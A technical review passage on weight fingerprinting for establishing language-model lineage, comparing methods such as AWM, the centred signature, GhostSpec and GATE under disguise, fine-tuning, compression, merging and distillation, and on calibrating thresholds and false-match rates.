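AWM needs a corrected form of CKA because the ordinary form gives high scores to unrelated data. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a score of 0.976 for unrelated tables with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. This matches the expected score for random tables with n rows and d columns, which is roughly d/(n + d). By the same formula, two unrelated 4,096-by-4,096 query matrices would score about 0.5. Most of the score comes from comparing each row with itself, which always gives a large positive number.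 The corrected form leaves out those comparisons, so unrelated matrices score close to zero.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs and 90 independent pairs of models. The independent pairs scored less than 0.005 on average and 0.015 at most. Every related pair scored higher than 0.015, so the AUROC was 1. On the same pairs, HuRef and the standard-deviation score of Yoon and colleagues both had an AUROC of 0.957. At a false-match rate of 1%, which allows no false matches among 90 pairs, HuRef would identify 87% of the related pairs and the standard-deviation score 75%.

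AWM assumes that normalisation allows someone to reorder the residual stream, flip signs or scale everything equally, but not to rotate it. Thakur and Khoury made the same mistake. After an arbitrary rotation, no column of the copy's embedding table would match a single column of the original's, and AWM would probably score the copy as independent.

AWM's list of changes also omits scaling pairs of entries in the query and key matrices, but this omission is less serious. If the weights were random, factors drawn log-uniformly from 0.5 to 2 would lower the score to about 0.80, and factors from 0.1 to 10 would lower it to about 0.47. Both scores are far above 0.015.

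### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury use a product of weight matrices from the feed-forward layer. In a gated model, this product is M = W_downW_up, and in older models it is the product of the layer's two matrices. M takes a vector from the residual stream and returns another of the same size, so reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change it.

Comparing these products directly gives slightly inflated scores, because training tends to give every model's products a similar diagonal. Thakur and Khoury suggest that this happens because the matrices at the two ends of a layer receive related updates. They remove the shared part by subtracting the average diagonal entry:

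R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the length of the vectors. For example, if M has rows (3, 1) and (0, 1), the average diagonal entry is 2, and R has rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). The signature φ is R divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or √3 in this example. This step cut the average similarity between independent GPT-2-style models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

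The lineage score for two models with n blocks is

score = (1/n) Σ φᵢᴬ · φᵢᴮ

where each term multiplies the two signatures entry by entry and adds up the results. A linear assignment first matches the blocks in case someone has changed their order. The method also reduces the similarity for blocks whose diagonals are unusually weak, because it treats them as unreliable. Both models must have the same depth and vector size.

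### The disguise experiment

Thakur and Khoury compared the signature with other methods on two sets of models of known ancestry. The first had 52 pairs of small residual networks, each with 16 blocks and 48-entry vectors. In 30 pairs, one model was a fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or slightly randomised copy of the other. The other 22 were 16 independent pairs and six pairs of a distilled student and its teacher. The second set had 45 pairs of GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights. Of these pairs, 21 were related, 21 were independent and three were distilled.

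They then disguised the models without changing their outputs. On the small networks, they reordered the neurons, rescaled them, or did both, and in one case they then fine-tuned further. On the GPT-2-style models they could only reorder neurons, because GELU rules out rescaling. The table gives the AUROC for each method. "Realigned weights" means matching the neurons' order and scale before comparing their weights, and "block distance" means matching whole blocks and measuring how far apart their weights are.

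| Disguise | Models | Centred signature | Realigned weights | Block distance | Singular values | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small networks | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| None | GPT-2 style | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Reordering | Small networks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Reordering | GPT-2 style | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Rescaling by 0.5 to 2 | Small networks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
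| Rescaling by 0.1 to 10 | Small networks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Reordering and rescaling | Small networks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| The same, then fine-tuning | Small networks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every copy looked less similar to its parent than every unrelated model did, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This can happen because independent models with the same design and training often have similar spectra, while even mild rescaling changes a copy's spectrum substantially. Rescaling by factors between 0.5 and 2 raises a matrix's spectral energy by about 35% on average. The result also suggests that Thakur and Khoury disguised only the copies, which is realistic because an honest developer has little reason to rescale neurons.

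An examiner couldn't fix this by treating dissimilar spectra as a sign of copying. Models with different training recipes also have dissimilar spectra, so the examiner would end up accusing their developers too.

Singular values did poorly on the GPT-2-style models even without a disguise, with an AUROC of 0.73. Reordering doesn't change singular values, so it can't have caused the rise to 0.76 in the disguised models. The rise probably came from some other difference between the two runs.

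AUROC measures only how well the scores rank related pairs above unrelated ones, so it can be perfect even when the margin is narrow. Thakur and Khoury also measured the gap between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs, in units of the scores' typical spread. On the small networks, reordering cut this gap from 76 to 2 for cosine similarity. For the centred signature, the gap stayed at 53 after reordering and fell only to 49 after the combined disguise and fine-tuning. Realigning the weights ranked the pairs as well as the signature did, but took 388 milliseconds per GPT-2-style pair, compared with 5 for the signature.

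The experiment doesn't show that GhostSpec or SELF would fail, because it used the singular values of individual matrices, not of matrix products. It also didn't rotate the residual stream.

### Rotation and rescaling

The singular values of individual matrices and the centred signature have opposite weaknesses. Rescaling neurons changes the singular values but cancels in the signature. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the singular values but turns R into QRQᵀ, whose entries no longer correspond to the original's.

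Someone could defeat the signature in GPT-2 or LLaMA without folding the normalisation scales, by reordering the entries of the stream and moving the scales along with them. Reordering is a special case of rotation.

The table shows how each fingerprint should respond to each disguise, assuming the examiner has folded the normalisation scales in both models. "Not used" means the method doesn't use the altered matrices.

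| Fingerprint | Rescaling neurons | Scaling within attention pairs | Reordering the stream | Rotating the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of individual matrices | Fails | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| GhostSpec and SELF | Not used | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| HuRef | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| AWM | Not used | Weaker | Survives | Fails |
| Centred signature | Survives | Not used | Fails | Fails |

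The spectrum of the feed-forward product W_downW_up would also survive all four changes, since multiplying the matrices cancels the rescaling and rotation doesn't change the singular values. But unrelated models can have similar spectra by chance, as GhostSpec's score of 0.78 illustrates. AWM and the centred signature give unrelated models scores much closer to zero because they compare directions as well.

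An examiner may be able to get both advantages by undoing the rotation first. Rotating the residual stream of LLaMA-2-7B rotates every token's embedding in the same way. The vocabulary's 32,000 tokens are far more than are needed to calculate a rotation of 4,096-entry vectors, and a standard formula gives the rotation that best aligns the two models' embedding tables. After reversing it, the examiner could calculate the centred signature as usual. The formula would also give a best rotation for unrelated models, so the examiner would have to align the independent pairs used for calibration in the same way.

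## What further training, compression and deliberate perturbation do

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization change a model's outputs, so no formula cancels them the way multiplying paired matrices cancels a disguise that leaves the outputs unchanged. The examiner needs to know how much each operation changes a fingerprint, and whether an altered copy can still be told apart from independent models.

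### How far a change can move singular values

Suppose that further training turns a weight matrix W into W + E. Weyl's inequality limits the effect on every singular value:

|σᵢ(W + E) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(E)

When a weight matrix is changed, none of its singular values can move by more than the largest singular value of the change. This limit is the same for large and small singular values, so the small ones can change by a much greater proportion.

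Take a matrix with singular values 10, 5 and 0.01, and a change to it whose largest singular value is 0.005. The matrix's largest singular value stays between 9.995 and 10.005, but its smallest can fall between 0.005 and 0.015. The condition number starts at 1,000 and can range from about 667 to 2,000. The stable rank starts at 1.25 and stays between 1.249 and 1.251.

If a change to a weight matrix is 1% as large as the original, both in its largest singular value and in the square root of its spectral energy, the stable rank can change by a factor of at most (1.01/0.99)², or about 4%. Fine-tuning can change the weights more than that. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), Vicuna's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9985 with those of LLaMA-2-7B, which implies a change about 5% as large as the original weights. The stable rank could then change by at most around 25%, and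 would approach that limit only if fine-tuning weakened the largest singular value while strengthening the others.

Quantization easily changes the condition number. The 4-bit version of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir examined had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, so its rounding errors were about 6% as large as the weights. In a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest singular value is about 2.56 and the smallest is typically around 0.0003. Random errors 6% as large as the entries of that matrix have a largest singular value of about 0.16, hundreds of times the matrix's smallest. The condition number of the quantized matrix therefore depends mainly on the rounding errors, while the spectral energy rises by only about 0.4%.

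Fine-tuning may also mainly affect directions with small singular values, according to a 2024 study by Max Staats, Matthias Thamm and Bernd Rosenow that Wang and colleagues cite. Removing those directions hurt performance more after fine-tuning than before it. This is why GhostSpec compares only the largest singular values.

Weyl's inequality does not limit how much the singular directions can change. If a matrix has singular values 3, 2.01 and 2.00, a change of size 0.01 can be enough to swap the order of the last two. The values hardly move, but the direction that was third is now among the top two. Fingerprints based on directions can therefore change substantially even when the spectrum stays almost the same.

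### Fine-tuning

Trace, the layer profile of spectral energy, barely changes with fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues use a second score, subspace alignment, to measure how much a fine-tuned model has changed. This score ignores the singular values and compares directions.

For each matrix, Chen and colleagues take the 256 output directions with the largest singular values in each model. If U_A and U_B hold these directions as columns, the singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the angles between the two sets. A cosine of 1 means that the sets share a direction, and 0 means that a direction in one is perpendicular to everything in the other. The score averages the three smallest cosines for each matrix, then the three lowest-scoring layers for each type of matrix, and finally the seven types, so it describes the directions that have moved furthest.

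In a controlled test, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on different amounts of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses. They also compared several official releases with their base models.

| Model | Compared with | Subspace alignment | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 5,200 Alpaca examples | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuned on 13,000 Alpaca examples | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.998 |
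| Fine-tuned on 26,000 Alpaca examples | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.889 | 0.998 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.814 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.632 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B | 0.184 | 0.999 |

A score of 0.184 does not indicate independence, because the score depends on only a few of the 256 directions. For the model trained on all of Alpaca, it would be 0.637 using only the worst direction in each matrix and 0.979 using the worst twenty. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, without any training, gives 0.357. A likely reason is that neighbouring singular values near the 256th are very close together, so a small change pushes some directions out of the leading set and brings others in.

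The score doesn't simply measure the amount of training either. Three versions of Qwen3-14B, two fine-tuned on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning, scored between 0.356 and 0.360. Such similar scores suggest that most of their difference from the comparison checkpoint came from something they share. They may, for instance, have branched off from an earlier one.

Chen and colleagues apply subspace alignment only to pairs that share a base. Two unrelated sets of 256 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score close to zero, not far below the score for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Trace is therefore better for establishing that a fine-tune has a given base, and subspace alignment is better for estimating how much someone has altered that base.

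The power-law exponents are similarly stable. Zhang and colleagues plotted spectra from LLaMA-3.1-8B and its fine-tune Tulu 3 and found exponents of about 2.85 for both. Three models trained further by reinforcement learning scored 0.99 on the group's heavy-tailed signature, as high as ordinary fine-tunes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GhostSpec, which did worse than in its developers' own tests. Two versions of LLaMA-2-7B adapted to Chinese scored 0.80 and 0.83, and Polaris-7B-Preview, one of the reinforcement-learning models, scored only 0.46. The unrelated LLaMA-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B scored 0.94 and 0.91 against LLaMA-2-7B. Some scores reach 1.00, although GhostSpec's main version cannot exceed 0.976, so Zhang and colleagues must have used a different version or scale. Whichever they used, no threshold can separate descendants from unrelated models when the unrelated models score higher.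 Zhang and colleagues compared GhostSpec with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

### Adapters, quantization and pruning

A low-rank adapter can change only a few singular values substantially. Adding a rank-8 correction to a matrix can move each singular value at most eight places up or down the original list. For example, the 100th largest value of the new matrix lies between the 92nd and 108th largest of the old one. Only the eight largest values can rise above the original maximum, and only the eight smallest can fall below the original minimum.

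This protects statistics that depend on the whole spectrum, but not stable rank or the condition number. Adding a rank-1 correction three times as strong as the largest singular value of a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would lower the matrix's stable rank from about 1,024 to about 109, but change its effective rank by less than 1%. Ordinary adapters are much weaker, but they can add new leading directions. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues that found such "intruder dimensions" in models fine-tuned with adapters.

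The table shows how five fingerprints respond to adapters and compression. The figures come from different models, so they can be compared only within a column. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Change | GATE | Centred signature | GhostSpec | Heavy-tailed signature | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter added to the weights | – | 0.998 | – | 0.99 | – |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.911 | 0.999 | – | – | 1.000 |
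| 4-bit quantization | 0.926 | – | – | – | 1.000 |
| Pruning 30% of weights | – | – | – | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 1.000 | – | 0.973 | 0.89 | – |
| Pruning 70% of weights | – | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.40 | – |
| Highest score for unrelated models | 0.229 | 0.004 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.622 |

He and colleagues found a lower GATE score for the 8-bit quantized version than for the 4-bit one, which is odd. An 8-bit format has 16 times as many levels as a 4-bit one, so its rounding errors should be about 16 times smaller. By Weyl's inequality, errors that small could hardly affect the 128 largest singular values. Neither Trace nor the centred signature shows this pattern. The lower score seems more likely to come from a problem in converting the compressed files back to ordinary weights than from the rounding itself.

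Pruning does less damage than you might expect from the share of weights removed, because the smallest weights carry little of the spectral energy. If a matrix's weights follow a normal distribution, deleting the smallest half removes about 7% of the energy, and deleting the smallest 70% removes about 22%. Thakur and Khoury found that the centred signature survived in small residual networks even after 85% of the weights were pruned. The lowest score at that level was 0.58, compared with a maximum of 0.20 for unrelated networks.

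The heavy-tailed signature is the exception. At 30% pruning, a copy of LLaMA-2-7B scores lower for similarity to the original than the unrelated LLaMA-7B does, and at 70% it scores lower than all six unrelated models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their signature compares the order of the layers' exponents, and heavy pruning presumably changes that order by affecting some layers more than others. In the same test, the weights still had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original at 70% pruning, so comparing the weights directly would have identified the copy.

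Structured pruning removes whole layers, neurons or attention heads, which makes the remaining matrices harder to match. He et al. compared Mistral-7B with a version missing six of its 32 layers and got a GATE score of 0.920. This result depends on their choice of eight depth groups. With seven groups, the lowest score among their six modified pairs was 0.864, and with sixteen it was 0.032. Removing layers shifts later ones into different groups, which matters more when the groups are small.

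Sheared-LLaMA is a harder case because its developers cut LLaMA-2-7B down to 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, then trained the smaller models further. GhostSpec scored the two models at 0.889 and 0.905, slightly above its threshold of 0.85.

### Continued pretraining

Training a model on hundreds of billions of new tokens moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does. *Transformers Are Born Biased* tested descendants of LLaMA-2-7B trained on 5 million to 500 billion additional tokens. A finance model trained on 5 million additional tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent.

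Code Llama is at the other end. Meta made it by training LLaMA-2, which had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, on about 500 billion more, mostly of program code. Thakur and Khoury measured a centred signature score of 0.336 for the 7-billion-weight version. That is far below Vicuna's score but still overwhelming evidence of ancestry, because independent models score almost zero. An examiner who expected every descendant to score near 1 would wrongly conclude that Code Llama did not come from LLaMA-2.

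The signature's similarity falls faster than that of the weights because the signature uses a product of two matrices. If each matrix has a cosine similarity of c with its original, and the new part is unrelated to the old one, the product's similarity is roughly c². A score of 0.336 therefore means c is about 0.58.

Llemma, a mathematics model built from Code Llama, is another step removed from LLaMA-2-7B. Wang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.505 between the two models' weights, but a GhostSpec score of 0.953. GhostSpec-corr, the simpler version that compares layer profiles, gives 0.760, not far above its threshold of 0.61. The programming version of Qwen2.5-3B scores 0.962 on GhostSpec and 0.941 on GhostSpec-corr.

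Zeng and colleagues covered the widest range of further training. Their method, AWM, perfectly identified related pairs that included models changed by extensive continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, extension to images and other media, pruning, and upcycling into mixture-of-experts models.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, offer an explanation for why the match survives so much training. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change a model's outputs, so it doesn't change the training loss. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and this direction has no component along such a rotation. Training can therefore change what the model computes without gradually rotating the coordinates of its residual stream.

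The argument is exact only for certain optimisers and with unlimited numerical precision. Most language models use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Zhang and Goldstein still report very strong matches for models trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

MDIR uses the token embeddings to find the rotation that best aligns two models. It then finds the reordering of the residual stream's entries that is closest to this rotation, and measures how well the two agree with a trace, which equals the number of entries when they match exactly. If nobody has rearranged the copy, the best rotation should leave each entry roughly where it was.

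Researchers tested whether a new tokenizer would defeat MDIR by replacing the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose vectors have 896 entries, with a table of zeros for a different vocabulary. They kept all the other weights, then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, the trace was 94.5 and MDIR found no significant match. After 3.3 billion, it correctly matched 828 of the 896 entries, and by 4.8 billion it matched them all. At the end of training, the trace was 325.9.

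The embeddings returned to their old orientation because the other matrices were still adapted to it. Replacing one conspicuous part of a model therefore doesn't remove the evidence for long. Early on, though, an examiner who looked only at the embeddings would have missed the copy, which is a good reason to compare the inner matrices too.

Continued pretraining could also make unrelated models look alike if their developers used the same data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* tested this by training a model's true descendants and a separately initialised model on the same new text. The scores from rival methods largely followed how similar the new text was to the original training data, but the paper's own fingerprint still identified the true descendants. An examiner comparing two specialised models should therefore include independent models with the same specialism among the background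 scores.

### Merging and expansion

A merged model has several parents, and the expected score depends on how those parents are related. Suppose that someone averages a model with an unrelated one of the same shape, giving them weights of w and 1 − w. If their matrices are about equally large, the cosine similarity between the merged matrix and the first parent's is

w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

The score is about 0.71 for an equal merge, and roughly the square of that, 0.5, for a product of two matrices such as the one in the centred signature. An intermediate score can therefore result from either partial inheritance or heavy further training.

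The spectrum is poor evidence of parentage for a model made by averaging two unrelated models. Averaging their weight matrices in equal parts shrinks the singular values by about 29%, because the entries partly cancel. The merged model's spectrum then resembles its parent's less than an unrelated model's ordinary spectrum does.

Thakur and Khoury tested this on small residual networks, with the reference model contributing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each merge. They counted a merge as related if the reference model's share was at least 50%. Singular values gave an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The shrinkage alone would give about 0.42. Cosine similarity and the centred signature both separated related from unrelated merges perfectly.

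The experiments also included partial copies, made by transplanting 4, 8, 12 or all 16 blocks from one network into an unrelated one. Singular values detected these copies perfectly because each transplanted block kept its original spectrum. The centred signature was slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.98. For a suspected transplant, the examiner should look at each block's score separately, since an average of 0.5 could come from half the blocks matching exactly or from all of them matching moderately.

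People usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model, and the merged weights stay close to that base. Chen and colleagues merged two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The merged model scored 1.000 on Trace against the base and both parents, and between 0.965 and 0.978 on subspace alignment. These scores establish a shared base but can't identify the two parents, because any other fine-tune of the same base would also have a Trace score close to 1.

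The heavy-tailed signature again does less well. Zhang and colleagues compared EvoLLM-JP, a Japanese mathematics model, with the three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B that went into it. The signature gave similarity scores of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.87, while the cosine similarity between the weights was 0.99 for each parent.

Developers can also expand a model by repeating layers or adding experts. Wang and colleagues tested Camelidae-8x7B, which adds experts to LLaMA-2-7B, and GhostSpec gave it the maximum score of 0.976. This was an easy case because GhostSpec uses only the attention matrices, and the experts are in the feed-forward layers.

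Zhang and Goldstein compared the value matrices of SOLAR-10.7B, the 48-layer model that modelDNA failed to match, with those of every layer in Mistral-7B. They found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, so the middle 16 appear twice. This agrees with the developers' account. MDIR also linked Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, from which Meta pruned them.

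### Distillation

Distillation alone passes on no weights, so Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored no higher on the centred signature than independently trained models did.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B might appear to contradict this. DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model, R1. Chen and colleagues list it under distillation and report a Trace score of 0.999. He and colleagues also use it to test distillation and report a GATE score of 0.985.

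But both comparisons are with Qwen models, not with R1, the teacher. Chen and colleagues compared the student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the checkpoint DeepSeek started from, and He and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same family. The scores are high because the student began as a copy of a Qwen model, and they would be high for any other fine-tune too. They don't show whether distillation itself leaves a trace in the weights.

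The training changed the model considerably, leaving its overall subspace alignment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 0.401. Alignment stayed at 1.000 for the key and value matrices but was only 0.11 to 0.13 for the query and feed-forward matrices. An examiner who relied on the directions in the feed-forward matrices could mistake this well-documented descendant for an independent model.

When a model's name includes "distill", the examiner has to ask which checkpoint the student started from. The examiner may be able to determine this from the weights, but evidence about the teacher has to come from the model's behaviour or its developer's records.

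### The measured cost of deliberate perturbation

Someone who has copied a model might change its weights to lower a fingerprint score, even if the model loses some quality. Researchers usually measure that loss by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

Random noise can ruin a model without hiding its origin. Zhang and Goldstein added noise to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B until the noise was as large as the original values. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MDIR still measured 99.2% of the maximum trace, and plain cosine similarity was 0.71, far above the level for unrelated models. The heavy-tailed signature also withstands noise. When Zhang and colleagues added noise of about that relative size to all the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, the score was still about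 0.98.

Targeted changes can lower similarity with less damage to the model. He and colleagues altered the gate matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to lower its GATE similarity to Qwen2.5-7B. The similarity fell from 1.0000 to 0.6519, and perplexity rose by 12.41%. When they limited the damage to the model, the similarity fell only to 0.8910 and perplexity rose by 3.08%. Random noise of comparable size left the similarity close to 1.

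How much protection this gives depends on the threshold. Both scores are well above those of the unrelated pairs in the main GATE test. But He and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for their larger set of models, and a change that raised perplexity by 3.08% was enough to bring a score below it. The examiner could not simply lower the threshold, because some unrelated pairs in that set already scored above 0.9.

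Suppressing the centred signature also increased error fairly little in the one test of it. Thakur and Khoury used small residual networks, where an independent model scored 0.084. Lowering a copy's score to that level raised its error by 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.054 raised the error by 12%. A large language model may be harder to disguise this way, because independent models of LLaMA-2-7B's size score much closer to zero, so a copy would have to lose almost all of its similarity to the original. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Thakur and Khoury warn that their result doesn't establish robustness to other attacks or architectures.

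Wang and colleagues tried a similar attack on GhostSpec. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a penalty for keeping the original singular values, and concluded that it was difficult to change the spectrum much without harming performance.

Each of these experiments targeted a single fingerprint. A change that lowers the GATE score does not necessarily affect the attention products that GhostSpec uses, and the altered gate matrices would still be almost identical to the originals if compared directly. Evading several methods at once would presumably be harder, but none of the experiments measured how much harder.

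## Setting a threshold and estimating false matches

A similarity score of 0.95 is strong evidence of copying only if independent models almost never score that high. The examiner estimates how often they do by scoring pairs of models known to have started from separate random weights. These scores form the null distribution. The examiner then chooses a threshold and reports a match if the suspect model scores above it. The false-match rate is the share of independent pairs that would also score above the threshold.

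An examiner has to set the threshold before seeing the suspect model's score, because afterwards they can nearly always find a threshold, or a version of the fingerprint, that gives the desired answer. Thakur and Khoury used two separately initialised GPT-2-style models for calibration, three for development and three for the final test. They call two models related only if the pair scores higher than every pair in the null distribution.

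### Choosing comparison models

The ideal comparison model has the same architecture and training recipe as the reference model but a different random initialization. Sharing a recipe makes models more similar, as pairs from one series show, so comparison models with very different recipes would make the background similarity look too low. An honest developer who used a recipe like the accuser's could then appear to have copied the model.

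He and colleagues partly addressed this problem by separately testing pairs with the same gate matrix dimensions and network depth. With 64 singular values per matrix, GATE's AUROC on these pairs was 0.98, so matrix size and depth don't explain its results. They didn't match the pairs by training recipe.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, faced the same choice with a behavioural test that checks whether the suspect model's next tokens match the reference model's more often than they match those of any of several control models. They warn that poorly chosen controls distort the baseline, and that training on similar data can produce false positives.

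Close comparison models are scarce because hardly anyone trains a large model twice. Untrained models take almost no compute to generate, but they help only with fingerprints that exist before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* describes one such fingerprint. Given random text, an untrained model predicts certain tokens far too often, and these tokens depend on its random initialization. Spectral statistics need trained comparison models because training moves a spectrum away from the values predicted from the matrix's shape.

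Comparison models count separately only if they were trained from separate random initializations. Ten fine-tunes of Mistral-7B would all get nearly the same score against LLaMA-2-7B, so they would add little to what Mistral-7B alone shows. Thakur and Khoury put the effective sample size of one of their tests at three, since it has 84 unrelated pairs but only three reference models. Counting pairs exaggerates the evidence even when the models are independent, because each model appears in many pairs. Twenty-five models form 300 pairs, and one unusual model would appear in 24 of them.

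### From an error rate to a probability

In their larger test of GATE, He and colleagues used 120 pairs drawn from 25 checkpoints. With a threshold of 0.9, GATE detected 27 of the 30 related pairs (90%) and wrongly flagged four of the 90 unrelated pairs (4.44%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 20, so a related pair is about 20 times as likely as an unrelated pair to produce a match.

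It doesn't follow that a suspect with a match is 20 times as likely to be related as unrelated. That also depends on how likely the relationship was before the test:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one suspect in 1,000 is related to the reference model. The odds before the test are 1 to 999, and a match multiplies them by 20, giving odds of 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. Among 100,000 suspects, GATE would flag 90 of the 100 related ones and about 4,440 of the 99,900 unrelated ones, so only 90 of roughly 4,530 matches would be correct.

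If other evidence had already put the probability of copying at 50%, the same match would raise it to about 95%. A starting probability of 10% would rise to 69%. An examiner can't determine the starting probability from the weights, so they should report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting probability to whoever weighs the rest of the evidence.

Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. Nikolić and colleagues report precision of 90–95%, meaning that 90–95% of the pairs they flagged were related. That figure depends on how common related pairs were in their benchmarks, so it would be much lower in a search where almost every candidate is unrelated.

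The likelihood ratio of 20 is uncertain. Four errors in 90 independent trials would be compatible with a false-match rate from 1.2% to 11%, so the ratio could be between about 8 and 74. The true uncertainty is greater because the pairs overlap. If two base models happen to have similar profiles, their fine-tunes will too, so the four false matches could come from a single coincidence. He and colleagues don't identify the four pairs.

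The GATE paper calls the threshold of 0.9 only an "empirical operating point". The figures come from keeping 64 singular values per matrix, which gave a higher AUROC on these same pairs than keeping 32, 128 or 256. With a threshold strict enough to exclude every unrelated pair, GATE detected 25 of the 30 related pairs using 64 values, but only 13 using 128, the setting in the paper's main experiments.

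Yet with 128 values, GATE had perfectly separated the smaller set of 29 pairs. Only 14 of those pairs were unrelated. If the true false-match rate were 4.44%, a sample of 14 unrelated pairs would contain no false matches about 53% of the time.

The ratio is also the same for every score above 0.9. A score of 0.9999 is probably stronger evidence than 0.91, since seven of the nine related pairs in the smaller set scored above 0.99. But to calculate how much stronger, the examiner would need to know how often unrelated pairs score that high, and 90 overlapping pairs are too few to estimate that.

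### Why random noise is the wrong baseline

It is tempting to skip the comparison models and take the false-match rate from a standard statistical formula. For GATE's eight-number profiles, the formula for a squared correlation of 0.9 gives

t = √(6 × 0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 7.35

Random profiles would reach this value about 3 times in 10,000, so we would expect about 0.03 false matches among the 90 unrelated pairs. There were four, about 140 times as many. If the pairs were independent, noise would produce four or more false matches about 3 times in 100 million.

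The profiles of unrelated models must therefore share trends over depth, and these trends alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose the statistic rises steadily from 1 to 8 over the eight depth groups in two unrelated models, and each value also has an independent random deviation of about 0.5. The squared correlation would typically be about 0.92, although the models share only the upward trend.

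The p-value that most statistical software reports with a correlation is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the profiles are unrelated noise, so rejecting it shows only that they follow a similar course.

### What seven independent models can establish

LLaMA-2-7B has an unusually good set of comparison models. Thakur and Khoury found seven independently trained models with the same architecture: two versions of OpenLLaMA, two of Baichuan, Amber, InternLM and Yi. If n comparison models are available and k of them score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

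p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

This works if an independent suspect would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With seven comparison models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Vicuna gets that p-value with a score of 0.996, but a suspect that scored 0.001 would get it too, because the formula uses only the ranking.

The false-match rate is similarly uncertain. None of the seven models produced a false match, but if the true rate were 35%, seven models would still produce none about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an examiner would need 299 independent models with no false matches, far more than any architecture has.

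In its text, the paper reports all seven scores as within 0.00005 of zero, but its table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. Since Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest independent score, an examiner should use 0.0004. The higher threshold doesn't change the result for Vicuna or even for Code Llama, which scored 0.336.

The discrepancy may have come from the step that matches blocks. If the signatures of two models pointed in random directions, their similarity would typically be about 1/4,096 per block, or 0.00004 after averaging over 32 blocks. The other six scores fit this well. But if a program searches for the best pairing of the blocks, even unrelated models will score roughly 0.0004. Four of the six low scores are negative, which such a search would almost never produce, so the program may have changed the block order only for OpenLLaMA-7B. Whatever the cause, the threshold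 will be too low unless the independent models go through the same search as the suspect.

The ranking discards much of the evidence because it ignores the size of each score. By the same calculation, Code Llama's score is nearly 8,000 times the typical deviation for random directions. To use that margin, the examiner has to make an assumption about how independent models relate to each other, and the strength of the result depends on whether that assumption is justified.

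### Exact p-values from reordered neurons

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang show how to justify such an assumption. Their method generates the null distribution from the reference model, so it needs no comparison models.

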